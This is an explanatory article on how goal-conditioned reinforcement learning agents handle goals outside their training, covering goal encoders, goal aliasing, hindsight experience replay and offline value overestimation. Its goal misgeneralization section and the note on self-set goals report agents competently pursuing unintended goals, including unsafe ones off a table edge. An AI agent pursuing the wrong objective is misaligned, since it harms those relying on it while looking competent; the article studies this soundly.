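# How goal-conditioned reinforcement learning agents behave when given goals outside their training

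## Goal-conditioned agents and goals outside their training

Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, the environment changes, and the agent receives a numerical reward. Training shifts it towards behaviour that collects more reward. In the standard set-up, each reward function defines one task, and a second task requires another round of training. In goal-conditioned reinforcement learning, the agent receives a goal as an extra input, such as a target position for a robot's hand, and a single trained network must pursue whichever goal it is given. When the goal was not in its training, the agent's behaviour depends on how it represents goals, which goals it trained on, and how the learning algorithm generalises from those goals to new ones.

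### States, returns and the value of a goal

The usual formal model is the Markov decision process. At each time step the environment is in a state s, the agent picks an action a, and a transition rule gives the probability of each possible next state. A policy is a rule for picking an action in each state. Its return is the sum of the rewards it collects, with later rewards weighted down by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1: r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … The value of a state is the average return from that state onwards.

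Goals enter through the reward. In the version that Yang, Lin and colleagues (2023) set out in *What is Essential for Unseen Goal Generalization of Offline Goal-conditioned RL?*, the reward is 1 when the part of the state that goals refer to, such as the position of a block, lies within a small distance of the goal g, and 0 otherwise. The policy becomes a goal-conditioned policy π(a | s, g), which chooses an action from the current state and the goal, and the value function gains a second argument:

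$$V^{\pi}(s,g)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,r(s_t,a_t,g)\;\Big|\;s_0=s\Big]$$

The expectation averages over the policy's actions and the environment's transitions. The policy is trained to maximise this expectation across starting states and goals drawn from a distribution p(g). Only the reward changes from one goal to the next, so the walls, gravity and the robot's joints stay the same.

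Suppose the agent gets a reward of 1 for the step that enters the goal, the episode ends there, and γ is 0.9. Then V(s, g) is 0.9² = 0.81 for a goal that the policy reaches in three steps, about 0.39 for one it reaches in ten, and 0 for one it never reaches. Under these rules, the value is a discounted probability of reaching the goal.

### Feeding the goal to a network

Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020), in *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, trace the idea of one agent for many goals to work by Kaelbling in 1993. Horde, a 2011 system, learned about many goals from a single stream of experience, but it kept a separate value function for each one, so it had no estimate for any other goal.

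Schaul, Horgan and colleagues (2015) removed that limit in *Universal Value Function Approximators*. They trained one network, V(s, g; θ), with weights θ, to estimate values across both states s and goals g. They reasoned that goals have as much structure as states. If the goals are squares on a grid, for example, the values for two neighbouring goals are nearly the same, so a network that has learned the values for one has most of what it needs for the other. The simplest design joins the state and goal into one input. In the two-stream design, one sub-network turns the state into a vector, another turns the goal into a vector of the same length, and a simple operation such as the dot product combines the two vectors into a value.

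Training the two-stream design starts with a table of known values that has a row for each state and a column for each goal. The next step is to find a short vector for every row and column such that their dot products approximately reproduce the table. The two sub-networks then learn to output those vectors. A goal's vector is therefore a summary of its column. It keeps what helps to reproduce the values of the training goals, and nothing in the procedure ensures that it keeps any other information about the goal. On a small grid, vectors with few dimensions were enough for the resulting policy to reach optimal behaviour, though the value estimates were still improving as dimensions were added.

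Schaul and colleagues tested new goals in several ways, with quite different results. In Lava World, a grid with deadly squares, they presented states and goals as small pixel grids, trained on a random half of the possible goals and tested on the other half. They report that the network interpolated with useful quality. In a maze of four rooms, they trained on goals in three rooms and tested on goals in the fourth. The policy scored 24%, plus or minus 8, on a scale where 0 is random movement and 100% is optimal. This is better than chance but far from competent, although they count it as successful extrapolation. The set-up also made the test easier, because training had already covered the fourth room's states, though never as goals, and the state and goal networks could share features.

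Both tests used goals absent from training, and both were supervised, so the network received true values instead of learning them from reward. For the arcade game Ms. Pac-Man, the team used values learned from reward. Each goal was a pellet on the screen, given by its raw coordinates. The network trained on 29 pellets, and the team compared its value maps for five others with those of a larger Horde. The maps were similar, but the paper gives no success rate for the resulting play. The team also tried bootstrapping, which updates a value estimate towards a target that contains another value estimate. Combining it with generalization over goals tended to make learning unstable.

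Borsa, Barreto and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Successor Features Approximators*, attribute this style of generalization to the ability of the network that receives the task description to interpolate. If they are right, agents should behave well near the training goals, but good behaviour is not guaranteed elsewhere. Their own proposal adds successor features, which are expected discounted sums of state features under a policy and can be used to compute values for many rewards.

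### What a goal encoder does

Later work uses the term "goal encoder" for the sub-network that turns a goal into a vector, and "goal embedding" for that vector. Colas and colleagues list several forms a goal can take: target coordinates for a block or for the agent itself, images of the desired scene, sentences such as "put the cylinder in the drawer", and one-hot codes, which pick one goal from a fixed set.

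Coordinates are the easy case because the distance between two coordinates usually tracks how far apart the two situations are. Raw images are much harder. According to *Self-supervised Visual Reinforcement Learning with Object-centric Representations* (2020), when camera images are the goal space, the reward corresponds poorly to distances in the underlying world. This is because a change of lighting alters thousands of pixels, while a small cube on the wrong side of the table alters a few dozen. Researchers therefore commonly use a network to map images into a compact vector space, called a latent space, and state goals there. Sentences are easy to encode but leave out physical detail. According to the survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026), this problem is likely to grow as tasks get longer and involve more interaction.

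Many systems, including the one in *Direction-Conditioned Policies for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026), contain two separate maps. A projection that the designer knows in advance extracts the relevant coordinates from the full state, such as the object's position. A goal encoder then maps those coordinates to a vector. The encoder is trained together with a contrastive critic, which scores how well a state-action embedding matches a goal embedding. Either map can erase a difference between two goals. For example, if the projection keeps only a cup's position, the encoder cannot recover whether the cup should stand upright.

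Most encoders also embed the goal without using the current state. *DAGR* (2026) points out that the goal's embedding is then the same wherever the agent is, which leaves the policy to work out which parts of the goal still require action.

It is still unsettled how much a better encoder helps with new goals. *Dual Goal Representations* (2025) says that a well-designed representation could "potentially" bring robust generalization to out-of-distribution goals. *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) argues that earlier comparisons changed the learning procedure and the embedding at the same time, which makes it hard to credit any gain to the information in the embedding. *Bilinear Flow Policy* (2026) reports substantial gains on unseen goals across five simulated and two real manipulation tasks, but it assumes compact goal representations,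 which need the least encoding, and leaves image and language goals to future work.

### Goal support and five kinds of novelty

An agent's goal support is the set of goals that its training can present with non-zero probability. For continuous goals, any exact point has probability zero, so a goal is in support if every small neighbourhood of it has non-zero probability. Any other goal is out of support. A goal can be in support even if the agent never met it in training. If training goals are drawn at random from a square region, for example, the agent meets only finitely many of them, but a fresh draw from that region is still in support. A good score on fresh draws is evidence about learning, but only weak evidence about performance on goals from outside the region.

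Whether a goal is in support depends on the goals used in training, not on what the agent can physically do. A shelf within easy reach is out of support if it was never a goal in training, while a point in mid-air that the arm cannot reach is in support if the designer samples targets from the whole room. Hindsight relabeling, which trains on a past trajectory as if a state it reached had been the goal, can also add goals that nobody requested.

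*A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) has a more general version of the same idea. It calls whatever varies between episodes a "context" and restricts training to a subset of contexts, giving the rest probability zero. A goal is one such context. Most papers prefer the phrase "out of distribution", which is looser. Yang and colleagues apply it to any test distribution over state-goal pairs that differs from the training distribution, so even a change in how often familiar goals appear would count.

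A request can be new in at least five ways. The mildest is a goal that lies between training goals. For example, an agent that has learned to stop at 0, 2 and 4 metres along a track might be asked to stop at 3 metres. If its network is reasonably smooth, it has a fair chance of succeeding. The Lava World test with half of the goals missing is of this type.

The training data do not determine the network's output for a goal beyond the training goals, such as 9 metres on the same track. The agent may still reach such a goal. In a simple task that Yang and colleagues use, a point moves on a plane and the best action is the displacement g − s, capped at the maximum step size. A network that has learned exactly this rule will reach any goal at any distance, but many other rules give the same actions on the training goals.

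A goal can also combine familiar attributes in an unfamiliar way, as when an agent that has fetched red cubes and blue balls is asked for a blue cube. In a physical example from the zero-shot survey, training varies friction while gravity stays at 1, or gravity while friction stays at 1, and the test sets both to 0.5. The agent has seen each value in training but never the two together. The survey calls this combinatorial interpolation.

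An agent can fail to reach a goal that is in support because it has never been in the starting state. More often, it has encountered both the state and the goal, but never in the same trajectory. *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?* (2025) describes the basic test, in which the agent trains on trajectories from s to a waypoint and from the waypoint to g, then must travel from s to g. Researchers call this stitching. *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning* (2024) calls it combinatorial generalisation, which can be confusing because the agent combines a state with a goal, not one attribute of a goal with another.

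Lastly, the goal may be infeasible, meaning that no policy could reach it from the current state. *Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning* (2024) treats a target as standing for a set of states and proves that the target is infeasible exactly when every state in the set is. Infeasibility can overlap with the other kinds of novelty, since a far-off goal or an odd combination may or may not be attainable. The sensible response to an infeasible goal is to decline it or ask for another, but an ordinary goal-conditioned policy can do neither because it outputs an action for every input.

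The zero-shot survey roughly ranks types of generalisation by difficulty. Interpolation along an ordered quantity is likely the easiest, followed by new combinations that involve unordered categories, then extrapolation along an ordered quantity, then extrapolation to unseen categories. The survey finds no reason to expect standard methods to generalise correctly in the harder cases. This is a 2021 judgement about reinforcement learning in general, not goals specifically, but it seems a fair prior.

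### A worked example: goals on a diagonal

An encoder can fit its training goals perfectly and still send the agent to the wrong place. Suppose an agent moves on a plane and all its training goals lie on the diagonal x = y, such as (1,1), (2,2) and (3,3). The encoder compresses each goal (x, y) to the single number x + y, so (1,1) becomes 2, (2,2) becomes 4 and (3,3) becomes 6. No two training goals share a code, so the policy can learn to reach every one of them by walking to (c/2, c/2) when it receives code c.

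If a user now requests (3,1), the encoder outputs 4, which is also the code for (2,2), so the agent walks to (2,2). This is goal aliasing, in which the encoder maps two goals that need different behaviour to the same or nearly the same embedding. Improving the policy cannot fix this, because the encoder removes the difference between the goals before the policy receives its input.

An encoder that outputs x alone fits the training goals equally well. It gives (3,1) the code 3, so the agent walks to (3,3). With an encoder that outputs y alone, the agent walks to (1,1). More generally, any encoder of the form ax + by separates all the diagonal goals if a + b is not zero. Given the goal (3,1), the agent then walks to the diagonal point (t,t), where t = (3a + b)/(a + b). With a = 2 and b = −1, that point is (5,5). Other values of a and b can send the agent to any point on the diagonal that training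 covered. The training goals don't favour any of these encoders over the others, so which one the agent learns depends on the network's architecture, its initial weights and the details of the optimiser.

The goal (3,1) is a new combination of familiar attributes: 3 has occurred as a first coordinate and 1 as a second coordinate, but never together. When two factors move only in lockstep during training, the zero-shot survey warns, the policy cannot learn that they vary independently at all. (The survey also defines combinatorial interpolation geometrically, by the convex hull of the training set. That version would leave out (3,1), since the hull of a straight line is the line itself. It would leave out the survey's own friction-and-gravity case as well, so the wording about familiar values in new pairs is the safer one.)

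An agent with the x + y encoder can succeed at interpolation and even extrapolation yet fail completely on new combinations of coordinates. The goal (2.5, 2.5), which lies between training goals, gets the code 5, and the agent reaches it. The goal (50, 50), which lies beyond them, gets the code 100, and the agent reaches it too if the policy has learned to halve the code. One training goal at (3, 1) would have exposed the problem, because x + y gives it the same code as (2, 2), and an encoder that outputs only x gives it the same code as (3, 3).

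A policy that receives raw coordinates, with no encoder, can still fail to distinguish between goals. If it is trained only on diagonal goals, its network can add the two coordinates in the first layer and use only their sum, and its training error will be just as low. The encoder in this example outputs a single number, while real encoders have many output dimensions, so experiments are needed to determine whether they lose distinctions in the same way.

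### Losing the skill or pursuing the wrong goal

The agent that walks to (2,2) is an example of goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills outside its training conditions but uses them for something other than the intended objective. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) formalizes this kind of failure and separates it from capability generalization failure, in which an agent outside its training conditions does nothing sensible. Their conference slides illustrate a loss of capability with a change of image contrast that corrupts what the agent observes.

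Their best-known demonstration uses CoinRun, a platform game that rewards the agent for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran competently to the end of the level. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced this failure, much as a single off-diagonal goal would have done in the earlier example. In a maze variant, the researchers trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time.

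To make the distinction precise, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of a trajectory, one in which it comes from an agent maximising some reward and one in which it comes from a fixed mechanism with no objective. Goal misgeneralization means that the test reward is low but the goal-directed explanation fits better. On a small grid, they calculated a 0.9999 probability that a policy was goal-directed when it walked to the goal's old location after the goal had moved. The probability was 0.07 for a policy that had memorised one route and got stuck when its starting point moved. By the same measure, a straight walk to (2,2) would look strongly goal-directed. They acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, so in practice people judge by eye or by checking where the agent ends up.

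Agents can respond to unfamiliar goals in quite an orderly way. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach particular coloured shapes in mazes, then tested each agent in mazes with pairs of objects, including colours and shapes it had never met. A single score per object predicted which of two objects an agent would reach more often in about 90% of held-out pairs, though the training objective didn't require this consistency. Shape generally mattered more than colour, but the reverse was true in the maze of Langosco and colleagues. Which feature matters more therefore evidently depends on the set-up, and neither result can safely be extended to another.

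None of the agents in these experiments received its goal as an input. The goal was implicit in the reward, so the results apply to goal-conditioned agents only by analogy. The corresponding failure in a goal-conditioned agent is wrong-goal pursuit, where the agent competently reaches, or settles at, a state other than the requested one.

Giving an agent its goal as an input does not by itself ensure that it does what people intend, which is the aim of AI alignment. In CoinRun, the reward was correct, but the coin and the end of the level predicted it equally well, so training did not settle which one the agent would pursue. A goal-conditioned agent avoids that ambiguity because the user states the target, but its encoder must still interpret the statement, and it learned how to do so from the training goals. Colas and colleagues observe that a goal gets its meaning from both the reward function,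 which determines whether the agent has achieved it, and the policy, which acts on it. Training has never brought the two into agreement outside the goal support. For example, a reward function for (3,1) gives reward only at (3,1), while the policy treats the same request as (2,2). Langosco and colleagues argue that such a failure may be more dangerous than incompetence, since a capable agent with the wrong goal can use its abilities to reach arbitrarily bad states, whereas an incapable one causes only accidents. The failure is also harder to notice, because someone watching the agent cross the plane to (2,2) would see nothing odd about its movements until it stopped.

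## Hindsight experience replay: training only on states already reached

When the reward is 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else, an agent that never reaches the goal gets the same reward whatever it does, so it learns nothing. In *Hindsight Experience Replay*, Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017) proposed a remedy, usually called HER, that is still standard. A trajectory that misses its goal still reaches other states, and the agent can train on it as if one of those states had been the goal. They compare this to a hockey player who shoots wide of the net on the right but can still learn that the shot would have scored if the net had been further to the right. HER makes sparse rewards workable, but it also shapes the goal support, because most training goals become states that the agent has already reached.

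### The algorithm

The paper's first test used a row of n bits. Each action flips one bit, and the agent must turn a random starting row into a random target row. With 50 bits there are about 10¹⁵ possible rows, so random flipping will almost never hit the target. A standard learning algorithm solved the task only up to 13 bits, but with HER it solved the task up to 50.

HER repeats these steps:

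1. Draw a goal g and a starting state. Run the current policy towards g, with some random exploration, and record every transition from a state s through an action a to the next state s′.
2. Store each transition in a memory, the replay buffer, together with g and the reward for g.
3. Pick one or more states that the agent has reached, and convert each one into a goal g′. For a task about moving a box, the conversion keeps the box's position and drops the rest of the state.
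4. Recompute the reward as if g′ had been the goal, and store the transition again with g′ and the new reward.
5. Draw a random batch from the buffer and update the value network and the policy in the usual way.

Step 4 is legitimate because only the reward depends on the goal, so the recorded transitions remain valid under g′. But the policy might have chosen different actions under g′, so HER needs an off-policy algorithm, which can learn from actions the current policy would not take. *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (2026) lists two further assumptions: the reward is binary, and a known function maps each state to the unique goal it achieves.

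That unique goal can be too specific when it is a complete state. Relabeling then turns "the block is here" into "the block is here and the arm's joints are at exactly these angles". Vélez García, Cazorla and Pomares (2026), in *Goal Sets, Not Goal States*, instead relabel with a set of states, and a query specifies which variables count towards success. They tested this with five offline algorithms, which learn from a fixed dataset without further interaction. It improved performance on tasks where irrelevant variables had been the main obstacle, and a single trained network could handle several kinds of query.

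### Relabeling a short trajectory by hand

Suppose an agent moves along a corridor of seven cells, numbered 0 to 6. It starts in cell 2 with the goal of reaching cell 6, takes three steps to the right, and runs out of time in cell 5. The trajectory has three transitions: 2 to 3, 3 to 4, and 4 to 5.

The "future" strategy relabels each transition with states that come later in the same episode. If it draws often enough, it produces six state-goal pairs:

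- from cell 2, the goals 3, 4 and 5
- from cell 3, the goals 4 and 5
- from cell 4, the goal 5

In the pairs (2,3), (3,4) and (4,5), the step enters the goal and earns a reward of 1. The other three pairs earn 0 immediately and get their values through bootstrapping, each from the next step's value for the same goal. (Some recent papers, including *GCHR* (2025) and Serris, Doncieux and Sigaud (2026), in *A tale of two goals*, define "future" to include the current state as well, which adds the trivial pairs (2,2), (3,3) and (4,4).)

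Andrychowicz and colleagues compared "future" with three other strategies. The last column shows the goals each strategy could attach to the step from cell 3 to cell 4.

| Strategy | Source of the extra goals | Goals for the step from 3 to 4 |
|---|---|---|
| final | the last state of the episode | 5 |
| future | later states in the episode | 4, 5 |
| episode | any state in the episode | 2, 3, 4, 5 |
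| random | any state met so far in training | any visited cell, such as 0 if an earlier episode went there |

"Future" relabeling never produces the pairs (3,2), (4,2) or (4,3), in which the goal lies behind the agent. Cell 5 never occurs as a starting point because no step leaves it, and cells 0, 1 and 6 never occur as relabeled goals. The "episode" strategy adds goals behind the agent but attaches them to steps to the right, all with a reward of 0, so the data still contain no example of moving left.

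If the agent had turned round and walked from 5 to 3, "future" relabeling would also have produced (5,4), (5,3) and (4,3). An agent that explores in both directions therefore collects these pairs. A fixed dataset of rightward walks never contains them, even though cell 3 can be in its goal support because walks from cell 2 reach it.

### Commanded goals

Cell 6 does enter training, through step 2. It is the commanded goal, the one the agent was told to pursue, and HER stores it alongside the relabeled goals. According to *USHER* (Schramm, Granados and colleagues, 2022), HER replays a transition with its commanded goal with probability 1/(k+1), which is 20% or 11% for the usual k values of 4 and 8. In the corridor, this adds the pairs (2,6), (3,6) and (4,6), all with a reward of 0.

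The goal support of an agent that trains online, by interacting with its environment, therefore includes both the states it reaches and the goals it is commanded to reach. But if the agent never reaches a commanded goal, its training data contain only failures for that goal and don't show how to reach it. Pitis, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Maximum Entropy Gain Exploration for Long Horizon Multi-goal Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a HER agent must still encounter a goal, or a sufficiently similar one, to learn it. They trained agents to lift a box to a commanded height. When the commanded height was raised, HER agents no longer solved the task in reasonable time, even though every target was in their goal support.

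Some methods train without commanded goals. Goal-conditioned supervised learning skips rewards and trains the policy to imitate its own recorded actions, usually with a later state in the trajectory as the goal. *Autonomous Learning From Success and Failure* (2025) criticises this method for ignoring that those actions failed to reach the original goal. In the corridor, such a policy would train on the goals 3, 4 and 5. If a user then asked for cell 6, it would output an action without having had any training signal about that cell. *Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning* describes a similar risk for agents that judge whether a target is attainable, and adds generated targets and targets from other episodes to the relabeling.

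Andrychowicz and colleagues write that HER lets an agent learn to achieve a goal "even if it has never observed it during training". In the bit-flipping task, any such goal is still within the support of the training distribution, because training draws its targets uniformly from all possible rows of bits.

### The original robot-arm experiments

The main experiments in the 2017 paper used a simulated robot arm with seven joints and a two-fingered gripper. The goal was always a target position for an object, given as raw coordinates with no separate goal encoder. In the pushing task, the arm had to move a box to a point within a 30 cm square on a table. In the sliding task, it had to hit a puck so that the puck stopped at a target beyond the arm's reach. In pick-and-place, the target was 10 to 45 cm up in the air. An episode succeeded if the object ended within 7 cm of the target, or within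 20 cm for sliding.

The base algorithm solved none of the three tasks without HER. With a bonus for visiting rare states, it made some progress, but only on sliding. With HER, it solved all three almost perfectly, on average across five training runs. HER helped even when every episode had the same goal, although learning was faster with varied goals.

The relabeling strategy also mattered. All the strategies except "random" solved pushing and pick-and-place almost perfectly, but only "future" did so on sliding, with four or eight relabeled goals for each commanded one. More than eight made performance worse, because commanded goals then made up too little of the buffer. The "random" strategy offers the widest choice of state-goal pairs but did worst, probably because a goal from an unrelated episode nearly always earns a reward of 0, which gives the agent little to learn from.

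In the pick-and-place task, the team could not train any policy from ordinary starting positions when every target was in the air. They therefore recorded a single state in which the gripper already held the box, and started half of the training episodes from it. They later found this was unnecessary if some targets were on the table and others in the air.

The task is difficult because relabeling can only use positions the box has already reached. While the box stays on the table, every relabeled goal is a point on the table, and the agent gets no reward when its target is in the air. Once the gripper holds the box, even clumsy arm movements carry it through the air, and relabeling turns each height it passes through into a goal. The mixed targets probably also helped by rewarding the agent for moving the box before it could lift it.

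The team also ran the pick-and-place policy on a physical robot. It succeeded in two of five trials, and in all five after they retrained it with noise in its observations. They attribute the early failures to small errors in estimating the box's position from camera images, so the trials are not evidence about goals outside the training range. The simulated results are not either, because the paper gives a single range of targets for each task and no results for targets outside it, such as one 60 cm above the table.

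### Choosing goals that the agent has rarely reached

HER leaves the choice of commanded goals to the designer, who may not know which goals are possible. For example, if goals are images, almost no random array of pixels shows a real scene. The agent can instead draw commanded goals from states it has already reached, but if it samples them uniformly, it will mostly practise reaching states it already visits often.

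*Skew-Fit* (Pong, Dalal and colleagues, 2019) corrects for this by giving rare states more weight. It estimates the density of each visited state and weights the state by that density raised to a power α between −1 and 0. Suppose a door is closed in 90% of the visited states and open in 10%. With α = 0, open doors make up 10% of the proposed goals. With α = −0.5 they make up 25%, and with α = −1 they make up half. A generative model learns to produce goals in the new proportions, and the agent uses these goals both as commands and for relabeling. Pong and colleagues prove that, as the process repeats, the goals spread evenly over all valid states. The proof assumes, among other things, that the policy always has some chance of ending up in any valid state.

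They tested this with image goals and a learned encoder. In three simulated arm tasks, the test goals were drawn uniformly from all valid states, a distribution the agents never had access to in training. Without the reweighting, the agent proposed goals in which the door was always closed and the puck was often still where it started, and it learned to reach only states near its starting point. With the reweighting, it learned to reach the whole range. This is closer to a test of out-of-support goals than the 2017 experiments, but the weaker agent may have failed either because it had not trained on the distant goals or because it had little practice at the movements they require. On a physical robot, the reweighted agent opened a door almost every time after five and a half hours of practice, while the agent without reweighting had only begun to open it after five hours.

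Maximum entropy gain exploration, by Pitis and colleagues, has the same aim but is simpler. The agent draws 100 goals from those it has achieved, discards any that seem too hard according to its value estimates, and pursues the rarest one left. After reaching that goal, it acts more randomly, which may take it to new states. Relabeling then turns those states into training goals. A variant shifts towards the user's goals as the achieved goals come to cover them. The team tested the method with coordinate goals on four tasks that ordinary HER failed to solve. In a point maze, it needed about a hundredth as many steps as the best earlier method, and in another task it learned to stack two blocks without demonstrations.

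Both methods can widen the support only as far as the agent can go. Reweighting cannot raise the share of a state the agent has never visited, and Pitis and colleagues draw every candidate from goals the agent has already achieved. A generative model may sometimes propose an unvisited state, but the agent gets no successful example of it until it arrives. A point inside a wall or above the arm's reach therefore stays out of training unless a designer sets it as a goal or a generator proposes it.

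Within the reachable states, though, exploration can remove some of the ambiguity that leads to goal aliasing. In the earlier example of goals on a diagonal, an agent that wandered across the plane would eventually pass through the off-diagonal point (3,1). Relabeling would make that point a training goal, which would rule out the encoder x + y.

Reachable goals are not always sensible. Pitis and colleagues trained an agent to stack blocks on a table without walls, and it began to pursue goals off the table's edge. Its performance started to deteriorate after about 5 million steps. They warn that an agent that sets its own goals without constraints may choose unsafe ones.

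Few studies directly measure how much of the goal space relabeling covers. Pong and colleagues came close with a small four-room world, which they divided into an 11 × 11 grid to measure how evenly the proposed goals were spread. Their method, Skew-Fit, reached full coverage, while sampling uniformly from past states mostly kept the goals near the start. Recent work tends to combine HER with another method for the goals it handles badly. For example, Serris and colleagues say that HER is not enough for distant goals, and they train policies to follow a planner's sequence of nearer ones.

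### Overrating lucky outcomes

Relabeling can also distort an agent's estimates for goals it has reached many times. Suppose a robot can take two routes to a charging point. The short route takes one step but works only 25% of the time; otherwise the robot breaks down in a ditch and the episode ends. The long route takes six steps and always works. With γ = 0.9, the short route is worth 0.25 and the long route 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, so the robot should take the long one.

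Now suppose the robot tries the short route 100 times and trains only on relabeled goals. The 25 successes become examples of reaching the charging point. The 75 breakdowns become examples of reaching the ditch, so they no longer count against the short route as a way to the charging point. Every remaining example for the charging point is a success, so the estimate for the short route rises to 1 and the robot takes it.

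Keeping the commanded goal reduces this error but does not remove it. With four relabeled copies for each original, the 25 successes provide 125 examples with a reward of 1, and the 75 breakdowns provide 75 examples with a reward of 0. The estimate is 125/200, or 0.625, still above 0.59. With eight copies, it is 0.75. In both cases, the robot chooses the short route and fails three times out of four.

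Schramm and colleagues call this survivorship bias and derive its size. Leaving out two quantities that their full formula also includes (the commanded goal and the number of steps left), it is:

$$p(s' \mid s,a,g)=p(s' \mid s,a)\,\frac{p(g \mid s')}{p(g \mid s,a)}$$

Here p(g | s′) is the probability that relabeling selects g after the agent has reached s′, and p(g | s, a) is the same probability before the outcome is settled. When the robot trains only on relabeled goals, a successful trip along the short route has p(g | s′) = 1 and p(g | s, a) = 0.25. Their ratio of 4 inflates the estimated success rate from the true 25% to 100%.

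Blier and Ollivier (2021), in *Unbiased Methods for Multi-Goal RL*, constructed a more extreme case by adding an action that moves the agent to a random state and freezes it there. Relabeling makes this action look like a good way to reach whichever state the agent lands in. They prove that HER overestimates the action's value for every goal, and in their experiments the agent learned to always choose it. They also prove that HER is unbiased if the environment is deterministic and every goal is reachable from every starting state. The standard simulated arm tasks are deterministic, which helps explain why HER does so well on them.

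This overestimation occurs for goals inside the support, so an agent that overrates its chances is not necessarily facing an unfamiliar goal. More data of the same kind will not correct the overestimation. In the robot example, 10,000 attempts would give the same 0.625.

Researchers have tried to remove the bias in two ways. Blier and Ollivier replaced this kind of hindsight sampling with algorithms that update the value of the state just reached and, separately, the value of a goal drawn independently of the trajectory. These algorithms handled the freezing action but failed on a simulated pushing task that HER solved. Schramm and colleagues kept the relabeling but weighted the examples to cancel the ratio in the formula. Their method matched HER on simulated arm tasks without randomness. When a simulated robot had to throw a ball to a target with a 50% chance of wind, their method succeeded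 75% of the time, compared with 55% for HER.

They also trained a wheeled robot to reach goals when its shorter path might be blocked. In simulation, the HER agent kept driving into the obstacle and succeeded about half the time, while the corrected agent hit it once, went round it, and succeeded nearly every time. On a physical robot, the corrected agent reached six of ten goals and the HER agent reached four, a difference too small to support a firm conclusion. The correction needs about two and a half times as many network evaluations per update, and its guarantee does not cover environments with hidden information. The throwing task was such an environment, because the wind was fixed at the start of each throw, and the method underestimated its returns on that task.

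## Actionable Models: overestimated values when a robot learns from a fixed dataset

The robot in the last example overrated the short route because relabeling hid the breakdowns. Offline training can inflate values even in an environment without randomness. The agent cannot test an action that its value network rates too highly, so the error stays, and bootstrapping passes it on to other estimates. The problem is worst for goals that no trajectory in the dataset reaches.

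### How bootstrapping inflates a value

Q-learning estimates Q(s, a, g), the return from taking action a in state s and then acting as well as possible towards goal g. For each recorded step from s to s′, it moves the estimate towards this target:

$$r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a',g)$$

The reward r comes from the data, but the maximum runs over all actions in s′, including ones that nobody tried. The network can only estimate their values, and the maximum tends to select an estimate that is too high.

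If a recorded step reaches the goal, the episode ends there and the target for that step is exactly 1, so the values of earlier steps depend partly on an observed reward. If no recorded step reaches the goal, every observed reward is 0 and each target is only a discounted copy of another estimate. An online agent would try an overrated action, fail to reach the goal and lower its estimate. An offline agent has no record of that action, so it can't correct the error.

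An example with illustrative numbers shows how large the overestimation can become. Suppose no policy can reach a certain goal, so its correct value is 0 everywhere. Each state offers ten actions, and the network's estimates for them have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. The largest of ten such errors averages about 0.154. With γ = 0.9, the first update raises the values to about 0.9 × 0.154 = 0.139. The second adds the largest error again, raising them to 0.9 × (0.139 + 0.154), or about 0.26. The values level off when v = 0.9(v + 0.154), which gives v ≈ 1.39. They exceed 1, the largest possible return, at the thirteenth update.

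The calculation assumes that the network spreads each increase to the untried actions too, and that errors at different actions and states are unrelated. Real errors are usually correlated. Some networks cap their output at 1, but even these could predict near-certain success for an impossible goal.

### Goal images and relabeled robot data

In *Actionable Models*, Chebotar, Hausman and colleagues (2021) trained robot arms offline to reach goals given as camera images. Their real-world dataset held more than 800,000 episodes, collected on seven arms by policies for 12 tasks, mostly versions of grasping and placing. The policies' success rates ranged from 5% to 55%. None took a goal as input, so the data contained no commanded goals.

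The value network receives the goal image stacked on the current camera image, so there is no separate goal encoder. To choose a movement, the robot samples 64 candidates, keeps the 10% with the highest values, and samples new candidates near those. This search approximates the maximum over actions, and it finds actions with overestimated values as readily as good ones.

Actionable Models relabels the data by cutting each trajectory at a random point and using the last state before the cut as the goal, with a reward of 1. Every relabeled example therefore ends in success. A network that rated all actions highly would fit these examples almost as well as a correct one, so values can be too high even without the effect of the maximum. In hindsight experience replay, failed attempts at commanded goals provide counterexamples, but this dataset had none.

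### A penalty on unseen actions

Chebotar and colleagues created artificial counterexamples. They assumed that any departure from the recorded actions misses the goal, unless some trajectory in the data shows a recovery. The loss for a recorded step is:

$$\big(Q(s,a,g)-y\big)^2+\mathbb{E}_{\tilde a}\big[\big(Q(s,\tilde a,g)-0\big)^2\big]$$

The target y is 1 if the step reaches g, and otherwise the discounted value of the policy's next action. The second term pulls the value of an unseen action ã towards 0. To find such actions, the method samples uniformly from the action space, discards samples close to the recorded action, and draws from the rest with probability proportional to exp(Q). Since values lie between 0 and 1, the highest-rated action is at most about 2.7 times as likely to be drawn as the lowest-rated one.

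This is a form of pessimism, which means deliberately lowering value estimates where data are scarce. It closely resembles conservative Q-learning, a 2020 method that also lowers the values of unseen actions. Chebotar and colleagues note that sampling actions in proportion to exp(Q) lets conservative Q-learning learn a lower bound on their true values.

In the ten-action example, if the penalty holds the nine untried actions at exactly 0 and only the recorded action keeps its error, the inflated value settles near 0.09 instead of 1.39. But the penalty can be wrong, because a slightly different grasp will often still pick up the object. Discarding samples close to the recorded action makes that mistake less common.

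### Goal chaining

Relabeling within a trajectory only trains the robot to reach goals that a single trajectory reached. Suppose one episode starts with a block on the table and ends with the gripper holding it, and another starts with the gripper holding the block and ends with the block in a fixture. No relabeled example goes from the block on the table to the block in the fixture.

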